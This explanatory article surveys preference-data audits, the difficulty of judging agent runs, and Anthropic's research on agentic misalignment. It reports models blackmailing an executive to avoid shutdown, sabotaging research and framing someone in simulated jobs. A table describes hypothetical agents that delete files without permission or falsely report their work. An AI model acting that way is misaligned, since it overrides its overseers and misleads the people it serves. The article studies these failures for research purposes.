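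| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 | 18% |

The strongest preference in the Arena data is against refusals. The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that the refusal was usually the right response to a toxic request, and the winning answer often contained unsafe material. Visitors had no instructions about harm, and many who typed such a request presumably wanted the model to comply.

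Anthropic's instructions to its annotators call for a suitably humble assistant. The feature behind the −14 for uncertainty combines honest doubt with deflection and confusion. Annotators had good reason to mark down deflection and confusion, which were common faults in the models of 2022, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the instructions. But a reward model trained on the labels may learn to penalise doubt of every kind. It may also learn to penalise all clarifying questions, which lost to direct advice even though Anthropic's guidance counted only needless ones as a fault.

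PRISM's participants seem to want answers that discuss a subject neutrally. They mark down both definite opinions and refusals to give any opinion. An answer that engages with a question about abortion scores 11 points higher than one that doesn't.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction but different kinds of answers to choose from. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone, style and whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment's answers were deliberately varied, and they differ in content more than style. For example, one may recommend a luxury hotel and another a cheap one. PRISM is therefore the better source on whether a model should discuss abortion, while Community Alignment is better on what a model should recommend.

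The examples suggest that sustainability scored −34 in Community Alignment because answers brought it up when the requests had nothing to do with it. The score is easy to misread as indifference to the environment, though 75% of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to lower the score of any answer about the environment, including an answer to someone who asked about it.

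### When mixed datasets disagree

To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues had an AI judge look for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each. A direct answer with specific details does better in almost every dataset, but several other features help in some and hurt in others. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. An informal tone does well on Arena, but PRISM's participants dislike it more than any of the other features. Reddit's readers favour answers that take a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators prefer answers that don't.

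Developers often mix datasets, as Meta did for Llama 2's reward models. Suppose jokes win 60% of the relevant pairs in one dataset and 40% in another of the same size. In the mixture they win 50%, so the reward model learns to give jokes no weight, which is wrong for both datasets. If the prompts reveal which dataset a pair came from, the model might instead learn separate preferences, and apply those from Reddit to questions written like Reddit posts. Movva and colleagues did not train a model on a mixture to see which happens.

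A similar conflict can exist within a single dataset. Annotators for Community Alignment strongly favour lists over paragraphs on average, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them prefer paragraphs. The researchers adjusted only this preference to each person, using 16 of that person's conversations as training data, and improved AUC on the person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer adapt the layout to each user without also tailoring answers to their politics.

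### Reversing 1,000 labels

In a more direct test of what the labels do, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the original Arena votes and evaluated it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers.

The researchers then swapped the winner and the loser in the 1,000 pairs where the anti-refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on safety, and its results on mathematics, instruction-following and the other subjects stayed about the same. The two Arena releases they used contained about 240,000 comparisons before filtering, so a small share of the votes had a large effect. The new model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and the test doesn't show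 how a chat model tuned with this reward model would behave.

Arena's public leaderboard ranks models using the same labels. Reversing the 1,000 votes moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The new ranking includes 1,000 votes that nobody cast, so it isn't the true one, but it shows how much a model could lose by refusing.

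### From labels to trained behaviour

The audit's associations don't show that a feature caused anyone's choice. Before starting, Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because those labels may depend on correctness, which embeddings probably don't capture. They also removed non-English prompts. The results therefore concern advice, opinion and conversation in English.

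The method also uses only the answers. Adding the prompt makes little difference on average, but in HH-RLHF, letting the features interact with the prompt raised the AUC of an embedding-based model from 0.647 to 0.674. That makes sense, since refusing is right for some requests in that dataset and wrong for others.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) link preference labels to the behaviour of a model trained on them. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but apply it to a language model's internal activity and group related features into concepts. For preference data from Ai2's Dolci collection, they measured which concepts appear more often in winning answers than in losing ones. They then tuned a version of Llama 3.1 on the data with DPO and checked which concepts became more common in its answers.

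The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes (an R² of 0.9). When the researchers predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, R² dropped to 0.58, perhaps because many of these kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. They took the test prompts from Dolci, which probably makes prediction easier than for unfamiliar requests. Still, the result is good evidence that a developer can predict much of what DPO will do from the pairs and labels before training.

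Some of the changes were unwelcome. DPO made several models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse fewer harmful requests. They also refused fewer harmless ones, which is an improvement. Llama 3.1 used more bold text and other formatting, invented more web links in answers on sensitive subjects, and flattered users more when they proposed physics theories.

The researchers could counteract some of this by subtracting a multiple of a concept's score from the reward, much as the BeaverTails method does with cost. Unlike reversing labels, this leaves the data unchanged, and adding the multiple instead can strengthen a behaviour. Of the methods they tried, this one most consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones, but it did not reliably remove the flattery about physics.

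### Asking a language model for the rule

An older method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), starts with labels and looks for the plain-language principles that best reproduce them. This reverses Anthropic's approach, which starts with written principles.

A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers group similar rules, keep one from each group and use a model to determine which answer each rule favours in other pairs. They keep the rules that apply to at least 10% of the pairs and match the annotators' choices more often than they contradict them. In a first test, the researchers labelled 30 invented pairs using rules such as preferring cats to dogs, and the method mostly recovered those rules.

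The table shows the results of applying three rules to real data. The first number is how often the rule picks the annotator's choice, so 50% would mean no preference. The number in brackets is the share of pairs to which the rule applies. AlpacaEval is a set of 648 comparisons, each labeled by four people.

| Rule: choose the answer that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
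| is overly long | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| uses a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality above information | Too few pairs | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

Both the last row and the newer audit show that PRISM's participants like neutrality and Arena's visitors don't. The rules are cruder, though, because they don't control for length, and a numbered list is often longer than a paragraph.

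Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using the ten strongest features for each dataset. Of the 50 features from their autoencoder, 43 significantly predicted labels, compared with 28 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The older method also missed the Arena preference for unsafe answers, but it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF when one regression included all the features. It tends to find broad principles and the autoencoder more specific ones, so an auditor could reasonably use both.

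Findeis and colleagues warn that several different sets of rules may explain the same labels equally well.

### Length and layout

The best-known hidden preference is for length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) is an early study of it, and later work has found that both reward models and automatic evaluators favour longer answers.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence, from a reanalysis of 29,347 answers in PRISM. Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety. The survey didn't ask about length, lists or refusals. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

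An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, the largest effect among the 12 features measured. Closeness to the prompt's subject added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and reminders that the assistant is an AI lowered the score by 2.14. Words of caution made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

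The median answer in PRISM has only 57 words, so people may have preferred longer answers because they contained more of what they wanted, not because they were padded. Participants also rated longer answers as more factual and informative, and they may have been right. In later turns, where both answers came from the same model, the effect of length shrank to 1.84 points. All 12 features together leave most of the variation in ratings unexplained.

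Participants' stated preferences were related to their ratings, but mostly at a general level. Those who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that *other* participants considered strong on it. But they didn't give more weight to the text features the researchers chose to represent that quality, perhaps because those features measured it poorly. For length, participants' comments on actual answers were more informative than their stated preferences. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

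Chatbot Arena adjusts its leaderboard for these effects. The site calculates each model's score with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the adjusted version adds terms for differences in length and Markdown:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(s(A) − s(B) + γ × style difference)

where s is a model's score. Suppose one model beats another in 57% of votes, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.28. If its longer, more heavily formatted answers account for 0.28, the adjusted scores are equal. This may take away deserved credit when the extra length contains useful information. It also changes only the ranking. A developer who downloads the votes as training data gets them without the adjustment and has to control for style separately.

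### Confidence, friendliness and agreement

A confident tone affects whether people judge an answer to be true, as well as how much they like it. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate answers for overall quality and another check them for ten types of error. An unjustified refusal lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors, which take more effort to spot than refusals, counted for much less, and annotators agreed less often on whether an answer contained one.

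One of the ten errors was exceeding the limits of a chatbot, for example by offering to make a phone call. This error was too rare in these answers for the study to show whether annotators minded it.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and hid this instruction from the annotators. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers, and thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

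Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. That alone is weak evidence that tone sways annotators, because confidence may be justified in good answers. The comparison with the researchers' checks is stronger evidence, although the researchers knew what they were looking for and the models date from 2023. It suggests that telling annotators to put truth first won't help much if they judge truth by tone.

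Friendliness seems to matter less. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that winning has almost no correlation with positive sentiment (0.017) or polite wording (−0.007). Opposite preferences may cancel out in such averages, and words like "please" and "thank you" are a crude measure of politeness. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every pleasant feature makes a response more likely to win.

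Agreeing with the user is different from being polite. A 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues examined sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Chen and colleagues summarise its finding as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Annotators who share a user's mistaken belief may also mark down an answer that corrects it.

A model that flatters did not necessarily learn to do so in preference tuning. Bhalla and colleagues found little clearly sycophantic material in the Dolci preference data apart from the physics examples. Llama 3.1 already scored high on general tests of sycophancy after training on demonstrations, and DPO changed the score only slightly.

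### What AI judges favour

AI judges share several human biases, according to the research that Chen and colleagues review. They don't get tired or skip fact-checking out of boredom, but they learned from people's texts and often from their preferences. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave the longest answer about vitamin D the top score, which would fit a preference for length. AI judges may also favour whichever answer comes first, so careful developers show each pair in both orders, or at least randomise the order.

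Written criteria can override a model judge's own preferences, but only partly. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in samples from AlpacaEval, so that the worse answer counted as the winner. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels only 27% of the time when asked to pick the better answer, and 66% of the time when given a list of principles derived from those labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same list. A developer whose criteria differ from a judge's preferences faces a milder form of this problem, and should check the judge's choices before training on them.

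AI judges are also a poor substitute for people when people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares language models' scores with human scores for 500 pairs of answers. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the correlation falls from 0.43 on all the pairs to 0.25 on the 60% with the most disagreement. For a reward model in the same test, it falls from 0.25 to 0.11 on the most disputed 65%. Some decline is inevitable, because an average of conflicting scores is harder to predict. A developer who replaces several annotators with one judge also loses the record of their disagreement, which is the only sign in the data that users might want different answers.

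## Why multi-step action is rarely judged

Audits of preference labels mostly find preferences about text, because the pairs in the datasets are nearly all text. Comparisons can also be used to judge actions, and researchers were already using them to train agents (programs that choose actions) five years before ChatGPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips in which simulated robots moved about or a program played Atari games.

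Each clip lasted one to two seconds. Contractors usually took three to five seconds to choose the better clip, call the two equal or give up on comparing them. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained on the model's scores. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each and gave more mixed results. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no existing score.

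People can therefore judge actions, and a reward model can learn from their judgements. Something else must explain why chat datasets contain so few of these judgements.

### How a single reply became the unit

OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) falls between the robots and the chat models. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and save passages as references. After at most 100 such actions, it wrote an answer based on the saved passages.

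Annotators made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers. They read the question and the first answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, and marked how well they supported each claim. They then did the same for the second answer and chose between the two. The procedure had no step for judging the model's searches or the pages it opened but did not use. Annotators judged the browsing only indirectly, through the passages it produced. The reward model learned only from the final choice, so the ratings of the references did not directly influence it.

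Anyone could inspect the browsing record, which Nakano and colleagues list as an advantage of their method. In reinforcement learning, however, the model received the reward model's score only at the end of a run. After each run, the researchers also had the model write 15 more answers from the same references, partly because the writing explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing did. The model therefore practised writing answers 16 times as often as it practised finding material.

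The WebGPT paper describes two risks of training a model on annotators' comparisons of answers that cite references. The model may pick references that annotators find convincing even if they don't represent the evidence fairly. And a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, which reinforcement learning would probably encourage. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only search and follow existing links. If it had, an annotator comparing two answers would have seen only that one of them had a good reference.

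The annotators for InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, both from 2022, judged models that had no browser and could only reply, so judging the reply covered everything the model did. This format stayed in use after models could do more. In 2025, HelpSteer3's annotators still had to skip requests to open a web page, although Meta had trained Llama 3 to search the web and run code in 2024.

### Giving two runs the same start

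Two answers to a chat message respond to the same text, but two runs of a multi-step task share the same situation only until their actions first differ. If one assistant begins by listing the files in the Downloads folder and another begins by deleting them, they then face different file systems, and comparing the fourth action of one with the fourth action of the other makes little sense. An annotator can still compare the complete runs if both started with the same files, but on a real laptop the second assistant would start with whatever the first one had left.

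Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset a simulation to a chosen state, so their clips usually began in different situations. They acknowledge that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret. For example, a robot may look better in one clip only because it was already upright. The method worked anyway, probably because a robot passes through similar positions many times, so the effects of a lucky start average out. They may not average out for a task like clearing out old files, which most people request only now and then.

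Meta avoided this problem by having annotators compare single messages. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they saw two possible next messages from the assistant and chose one, or edited one if both had major problems. That message then became part of the conversation, and the task continued. Some messages called a tool (a search engine, a Python interpreter or the mathematics service Wolfram Alpha), and others contained reasoning about the tool's output. Annotators could not rank or edit the output itself.

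Llama 3's tool-use comparisons began with single tool calls, moved on to conversations, and ended with tasks of several steps. Some of these tasks had more than three steps, and in some a tool gave an unsatisfying result. The category that includes these comparisons makes up 5.89% of Llama 3's preference data.

On the laptop, the annotator might choose between a message that lists the folder and one that deletes it. If the annotator picks the first, the assistant reads the files and then proposes two next messages. Both candidates always start from the same situation, and the rejected deletion never has to run. But the annotator judges a command by how it looks. Meta's description doesn't include running both commands and comparing the results, so the annotator could pick a command that looks reasonable but deletes the wrong files. An annotator also can't use this method to prefer one ten-step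 plan over another.

Apple's later account of similar work, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes an annotation platform with tools and databases that people wrote to be realistic. An annotator types a request, and the model can make any number of tool calls before replying. The platform then shows the whole trajectory, including every call and result. The annotator can go back to any turn, restore the databases to their state at that point, correct the mistake and let the model continue.

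The result is a tree whose stem is a valid trajectory and whose branches are abandoned attempts. Apple describes the stem as material for training on demonstrations. But wherever a branch leaves the stem, a rejected action and a corrected one share the same history, as a preference record requires.

Apple's platform shows that developers can reset environments they have built. They can't reset a live website that changes between two runs, or take back an email that has reached a customer.

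### The cost of reading

The average reply in Llama 3's preference data has 284 tokens, so an annotator reads 568 tokens to compare two. If the annotator instead compared two runs of 30 steps, with 1,000 tokens per step including what the tools return, they would read 60,000 tokens, about 106 times as many. At 240 words a minute, reading the two replies would take about two minutes, and reading the two runs would take about three hours.

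The step length is an assumption, and the ratio ignores the earlier conversation in a chat. With that included, the annotator would read about 1,300 tokens, and the two runs would be only about 45 times as long. (The annotator has usually read the earlier conversation already, while taking part in it.)

Meta found it "largely impractical" to have people annotate examples with long contexts, because reading them is tedious and slow. It used mostly synthetic data for those examples. The long-context examples in its demonstrations average about 38,000 tokens, not much longer than one of the imagined runs.

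In practice, people don't read every word of a trajectory. Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of made-up information in the work of industrial AI agents, spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each one. They started from an AI judge's assessment, which may have saved them time. At ten minutes per trajectory, comparing a pair would take 20 minutes, about twice as long as a WebGPT comparison, which didn't involve reading the browsing record.

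Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At 20 minutes each, 5,000 comparisons of agent runs would take about 1,700 hours and cost about $12,000 at the same wage, which a large laboratory could easily afford. Matching the 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 would take about 470,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. People who can follow what a coding agent is doing also expect to be paid more than the minimum wage.

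Longer recordings also give less information for the time spent judging them. In the robot experiments, a comparison of longer clips taught the reward model more than a comparison of shorter ones, but less per frame. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length.

The researchers also could not collect all the comparisons in advance. When they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the agent's behaviour later changed in ways the reward model did not cover. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. A developer who wanted human judgements of agent runs would probably also have to keep collecting them throughout training.

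Judging a single step still requires reading the history that led to it. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) includes 1,150 pairs in which two possible next steps follow the same history. The steps average about 69 tokens each and the histories 3,340, so someone new to a pair would spend about 96% of the reading on the history. In Meta's procedure, the annotator follows the task from the beginning and reads each result once, which spreads the reading across the steps.

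A narrow question can make whole runs easier to compare. For *RideWay* (2026), annotators read two complete, successful runs of the same task and decided only which had fewer avoidable detours, with ties allowed. They still needed to know the task, because a tool call that looks unnecessary may be a sensible check. *PADMÉ* (2026) also has people compare whole agent conversations on one named criterion at a time. Under its instructions, a conversation can fail the task and still win on the criterion. Annotators can decide most pairs without opening the tool list or the agent's rules, which stay hidden until clicked.

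Unsuitable software is a less fundamental difficulty. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for labelling agent runs, explains that general annotation programs were built for documents and passages of text. An agent run can contain steps within steps, for instance when one agent hands part of a job to another. Some programs display such runs, but they weren't designed to collect structured human judgements.

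### What a transcript doesn't show

Even a patient reader can judge only what the record contains. The usual score for the simulated robots penalizes large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a person watching a video can't see torques. Two robots might walk equally well on screen while one strains its joints.

Many commands also produce little output about what they did. A command that deletes 200 files may return an empty line, whether the files were old installers or the only copies of somebody's photographs. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which classifies errors in agent runs, warns that some errors may not be observable in the recorded evidence. A developer can record more, for example by listing the files before and after each run, but no recording will show that the user will need one of the deleted files later.

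People can often agree about an agent's actions when they can see the evidence. Annotators for *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents with tools, rated how risky an agent's completed tool calls were and how helpful the agent was. On 100 groups of related tasks, pairs of annotators gave the same risk rating 91.5% of the time, but the same helpfulness rating only 49.6%. Much of the agreement on risk could be due to chance if most of the calls were harmless. Still, these figures are not evidence that actions are harder to judge than words.

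In *Harness-Bench*, two people each reviewed 100 trajectories and agreed on the complete set of errors in 97% of them. The researchers classified only errors with enough evidence in the record, which must have made agreement easier.

### One label for thirty steps

A label for a whole run doesn't record which step earned it. Christiano and colleagues give every step its own score and add the scores up. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

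P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … ) − (r(b₁) + r(b₂) + … ))

where r(a₁) is the score of the first action in run A, given the situation at that moment, and r(b₁) is the score of the first action in run B.

Suppose an annotator prefers run A, in which the assistant lists the files, asks the user, and deletes what the user approves. For simplicity, suppose the scores in run B add up to zero. The table shows three ways to score the steps of run A.

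| Step in run A | First scoring | Second scoring | Third scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the files | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Asks the user | 0.6 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Deletes the approved files | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.8** |

All three give run A a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37, so the label can't distinguish between them, although the third treats asking the user as a fault. Training raises the score of every step in run A equally, in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and lowers the score of every step in run B by the same amount. If run B contained one excellent step, that step's score would fall too.

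Comparing many pairs of runs can separate the effects of individual steps. If both runs in a pair begin by listing the same files, that step doesn't affect the comparison. If labelers keep preferring runs that include a question to the user, the score for asking will rise. But each label only picks one of two runs, so it carries at most one bit of information, however many steps the runs have. Longer runs generally need more labels, and each label takes longer to produce.

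This problem, known as credit assignment, also occurs in chat. The 284 tokens of a reply share one label, and reward models still learn something useful from it. The problem makes judgements of long runs less efficient but doesn't rule them out.

A developer could ask for a label on every step instead. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a step is good if it is correct and clearly advances the task, and bad if, for example, it invents evidence, breaks a rule or repeats a failed action without changing the approach. A run of 30 steps then needs 30 judgements, some of them difficult. *ROSS* (2026), which presents a method for training models on selected parts of their own runs, explains that a failed tool call may be the negative result of a reasonable test. A step can also be wrong even if the run ends in success.

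*ROSS* also notes that a reviewer can't mark an action the agent failed to take, because there is no text to mark. But an annotator comparing two assistants can prefer the one that asks before deleting, without having to find where the other should have asked.

Some developers score steps automatically. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to do this, each with a drawback. One is to let the agent finish and then work backwards from the result, which wastes computing time on runs that have already failed. Another is to have an AI judge assess every step, which costs money. A third is to measure how likely the model is to find the correct answer after each step, which requires having the correct answer.

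Kim and colleagues' own method estimates from a model's internal activity whether a step is correct. In their first attempt, the estimates favoured steps that continued an earlier error over steps that repaired it. Using these estimates as a reward would have trained the agent not to correct its mistakes. The researchers reduced the problem by adding signals about which parts of the earlier text the model attends to. On ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, the improved method reached an AUC of 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. It needs labelled examples of correct and incorrect steps only once, before the agent's training begins.

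### When a program can check the result

For many tasks, a developer can train on results that a program can check instead of on human judgements, as DeepSeek did for much of R1's training. Meta also used checks to select Llama 3's training examples. It ran code to discard faulty reasoning, and removed about 30% of one set of generated tool-use examples because they had formatting problems or calls that could not run.

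An automated check costs almost nothing per run and gives the same result every time. It doesn't solve credit assignment, since all the steps still share one result at the end. Developers use it anyway, which is another sign that having one label for many steps isn't the main reason for the lack of human judgements.

The bigger problem is what the check leaves out. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on a copy of the laptop, and a program passes any run that frees 30 gigabytes and leaves the photos alone. Here are five possible runs:

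| What the assistant does | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the user 200 old files and deletes them after approval | Pass | Nothing |
| Deletes the same files without asking | Pass | Missing permission |
| Deletes them after approval, along with a folder of tax returns that the user never saw | Pass | A harmful side effect |
| Deletes them after approval, then claims to have opened each one first | Pass | A false report |
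| Shows the list, gets no reply and stops | Fail | A good reason for not finishing |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method for such tasks, has the model attempt a task several times and compares each result with the average. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, these five runs average 0.8. The four passing runs are each 0.2 above average, and the cautious one is 0.8 below. Training would make all four more likely, including the three with serious faults, and would discourage the assistant from waiting for permission.

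The developer can add automated checks, such as whether the user approved a list before the first deletion or whether anything outside the list has changed. Checking the report is harder, since somebody has to decide which claims in it need evidence. Each rule also covers only a fault that the developer has thought of, while a person reading the run might notice other faults, such as the assistant deleting the tax returns.

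Checks also miss differences between runs that get the same result. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, compared AI agents on several sets of tasks and found that about 75% of the comparisons were ties when only success counted. Counting how much progress the agents made, and how soon, reduced the ties to about 35%. These preferences come from a formula and contain no human judgements. An agent that stops to ask for permission loses to one that finishes sooner without asking, so a finer measure can still favour the worse run. *Harness-Bench* also finds that a run can get a high final score despite errors that the agent later corrected.

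### Which obstacles would remain

Developers could remove much of the difficulty with money or engineering, but some of it comes with judging long runs in the real world.

| Obstacle | What developers can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and software made for chat | Replace them | Nothing |
| Different starting points | Use copies that they can reset | Live websites and other people |
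| Reading time | Pay for it, or ask narrower questions | Longer runs take longer to judge |
| Invisible effects | Record the environment before and after | Effects that appear later or elsewhere |
| One label for many steps | Label single steps or collect more comparisons | A step's value may depend on later ones |
| Program checks as a cheap alternative | Add checks for permission and side effects | Faults that nobody thought to check for |

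Annotators probably came to compare replies because the chat models of 2022 took no actions to judge. This has changed little since, most likely because agent runs are slow for people to read and quick for programs to check. At 20 minutes per comparison, a person can make three comparisons in an hour, while a program can check thousands of runs. The benchmarks that developers publish also mostly reward the same successes that the program checks.

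The available datasets are consistent with this explanation, but no laboratory has published the costs that would settle it. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer et al., 2026) describes preference data for tool calls as extremely scarce, especially in realistic multi-turn conversations. Even *Davinci-Tool*, whose developers collected comparisons of actions, has 26 demonstrations for every preference pair.

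## How models tuned on chat preferences behave when given tools

A model tuned on comparisons of chat replies might still act well when given tools. Anthropic had reason to study whether it does, because its models had behaved badly in simulated jobs after safety training that was almost entirely chat.

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* introduced these simulations in 2025. In the best-known one, a model handling a fictional company's email learns from the messages that the company is about to shut it down and that the man in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, argue against it or threaten to expose him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's 2026 article *Teaching Claude why*. Models from several other developers also took harmful actions in such tests.

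### Three explanations for the blackmail

The longer research account behind that article considers where this behaviour came from. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with three hypotheses:

- Anthropic's training in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Other training, such as the tasks that build a model's skills, had generalised badly.
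- Safety training hadn't covered situations like these, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers now think the gap in safety training is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of the data it used to teach helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was ordinary RLHF chat data with no agentic tool use. That had been enough when people used models mainly for conversation.

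If a model falls back on pretraining, better pretraining text should improve its behaviour. Many science-fiction stories portray an AI that turns on people, and the blackmail scenario resembles the opening of one. Kutasov and colleagues therefore trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well, none written to address blackmail. They then gave it the same general chat training as a comparison model. The model trained on the stories took the harmful option less often. A much larger collection, which combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

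In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The researchers suspect that the model had partly stopped acting as the Claude character that safety training had shaped. This can explain only some of the misbehaviour, because it was still fairly common under the name Claude.

A third piece of evidence comes from reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a small model this way, including one without the special documents, and the models' behaviour improved. In a similar run on safety data, Anthropic found that the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

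These runs are good evidence that the safety training did not teach blackmail. They are weaker evidence about the second hypothesis, because their reinforcement learning left out the suspected skill-building tasks. The success of the stories is also only indirect evidence, since better pretraining text might reduce blackmail whatever its cause. The missing coverage is the most plausible of the three explanations, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test it by retraining Claude 4 with comparisons of actions.

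### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

The researchers tried training directly on actions. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, each giving an assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. Such a scenario is called a *honeypot* because it offers the model a tempting wrong choice.

An AI judge removed the transcripts in which the assistant gave in to the temptation to misbehave. The remaining transcripts, about 10,000 in number and 30 million tokens in total, all showed correct behaviour in situations very similar to the test. But training Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them reduced its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. This rate is the share of runs with harmful actions, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

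Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's own reward model worked even worse, though Kutasov and colleagues give no figure. They believe that this model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated on what good behaviour looks like in such a setting. This is the part of their study most relevant to preference labels. If the reward model was trained mainly on labels for chat replies, it had little basis for scoring how an agent responds to a chance to sabotage a rival.

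Better explanations helped far more than better filtering. The researchers generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. In the most effective version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this instruction before training, so the model trained only on the resulting responses. Training on these transcripts reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%.

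The assistant refused the unethical option in both sets of transcripts. In one transcript from the first set, an agent that assesses damaged boats mostly discusses a rival system's faults before it rules out sabotage. In one from the second set, an agent explains why altering performance records would be falsification and looks for a proper way to object. These explanations appear in the response itself because the researchers turned off the model's separate reasoning text.

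Cutting every dataset to exactly 8,000 transcripts didn't remove the difference, so the amount of data didn't cause it. A larger set of about 85 million tokens with the better responses brought the rate down to about 1%.

However, training on near copies of a test can fix the measured behaviour without fixing much else. The models trained on honeypots did not improve on Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a broader range of situations. Anthropic also trained the production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

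### Advice that changed actions

The best alternative was a dataset that contained only chat, which Kutasov and colleagues call *difficult advice*. In each conversation, a user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. The assistant only advises the user, who is the one facing the dilemma.

In one example, a person in charge of a power grid's computer security complains that attacks move faster than staff can approve countermeasures. They ask how much of the network an automated system should be allowed to affect without approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It suggests letting software take minor, reversible steps immediately and having a person approve anything that could seriously disrupt the power supply. It also asks why an earlier automated response caused a power cut.

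Just 3 million tokens of such advice had the same effect on the tests as the 85-million-token set of honeypots.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Who faces the dilemma | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional data | – | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, filtered by an AI judge | About 30 million | The assistant | 15% |
| Honeypots, filtered by the reward model | – | The assistant | Worse than 15% |
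| Honeypots with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | The assistant | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | About 85 million | The assistant | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | The user | About 1% |
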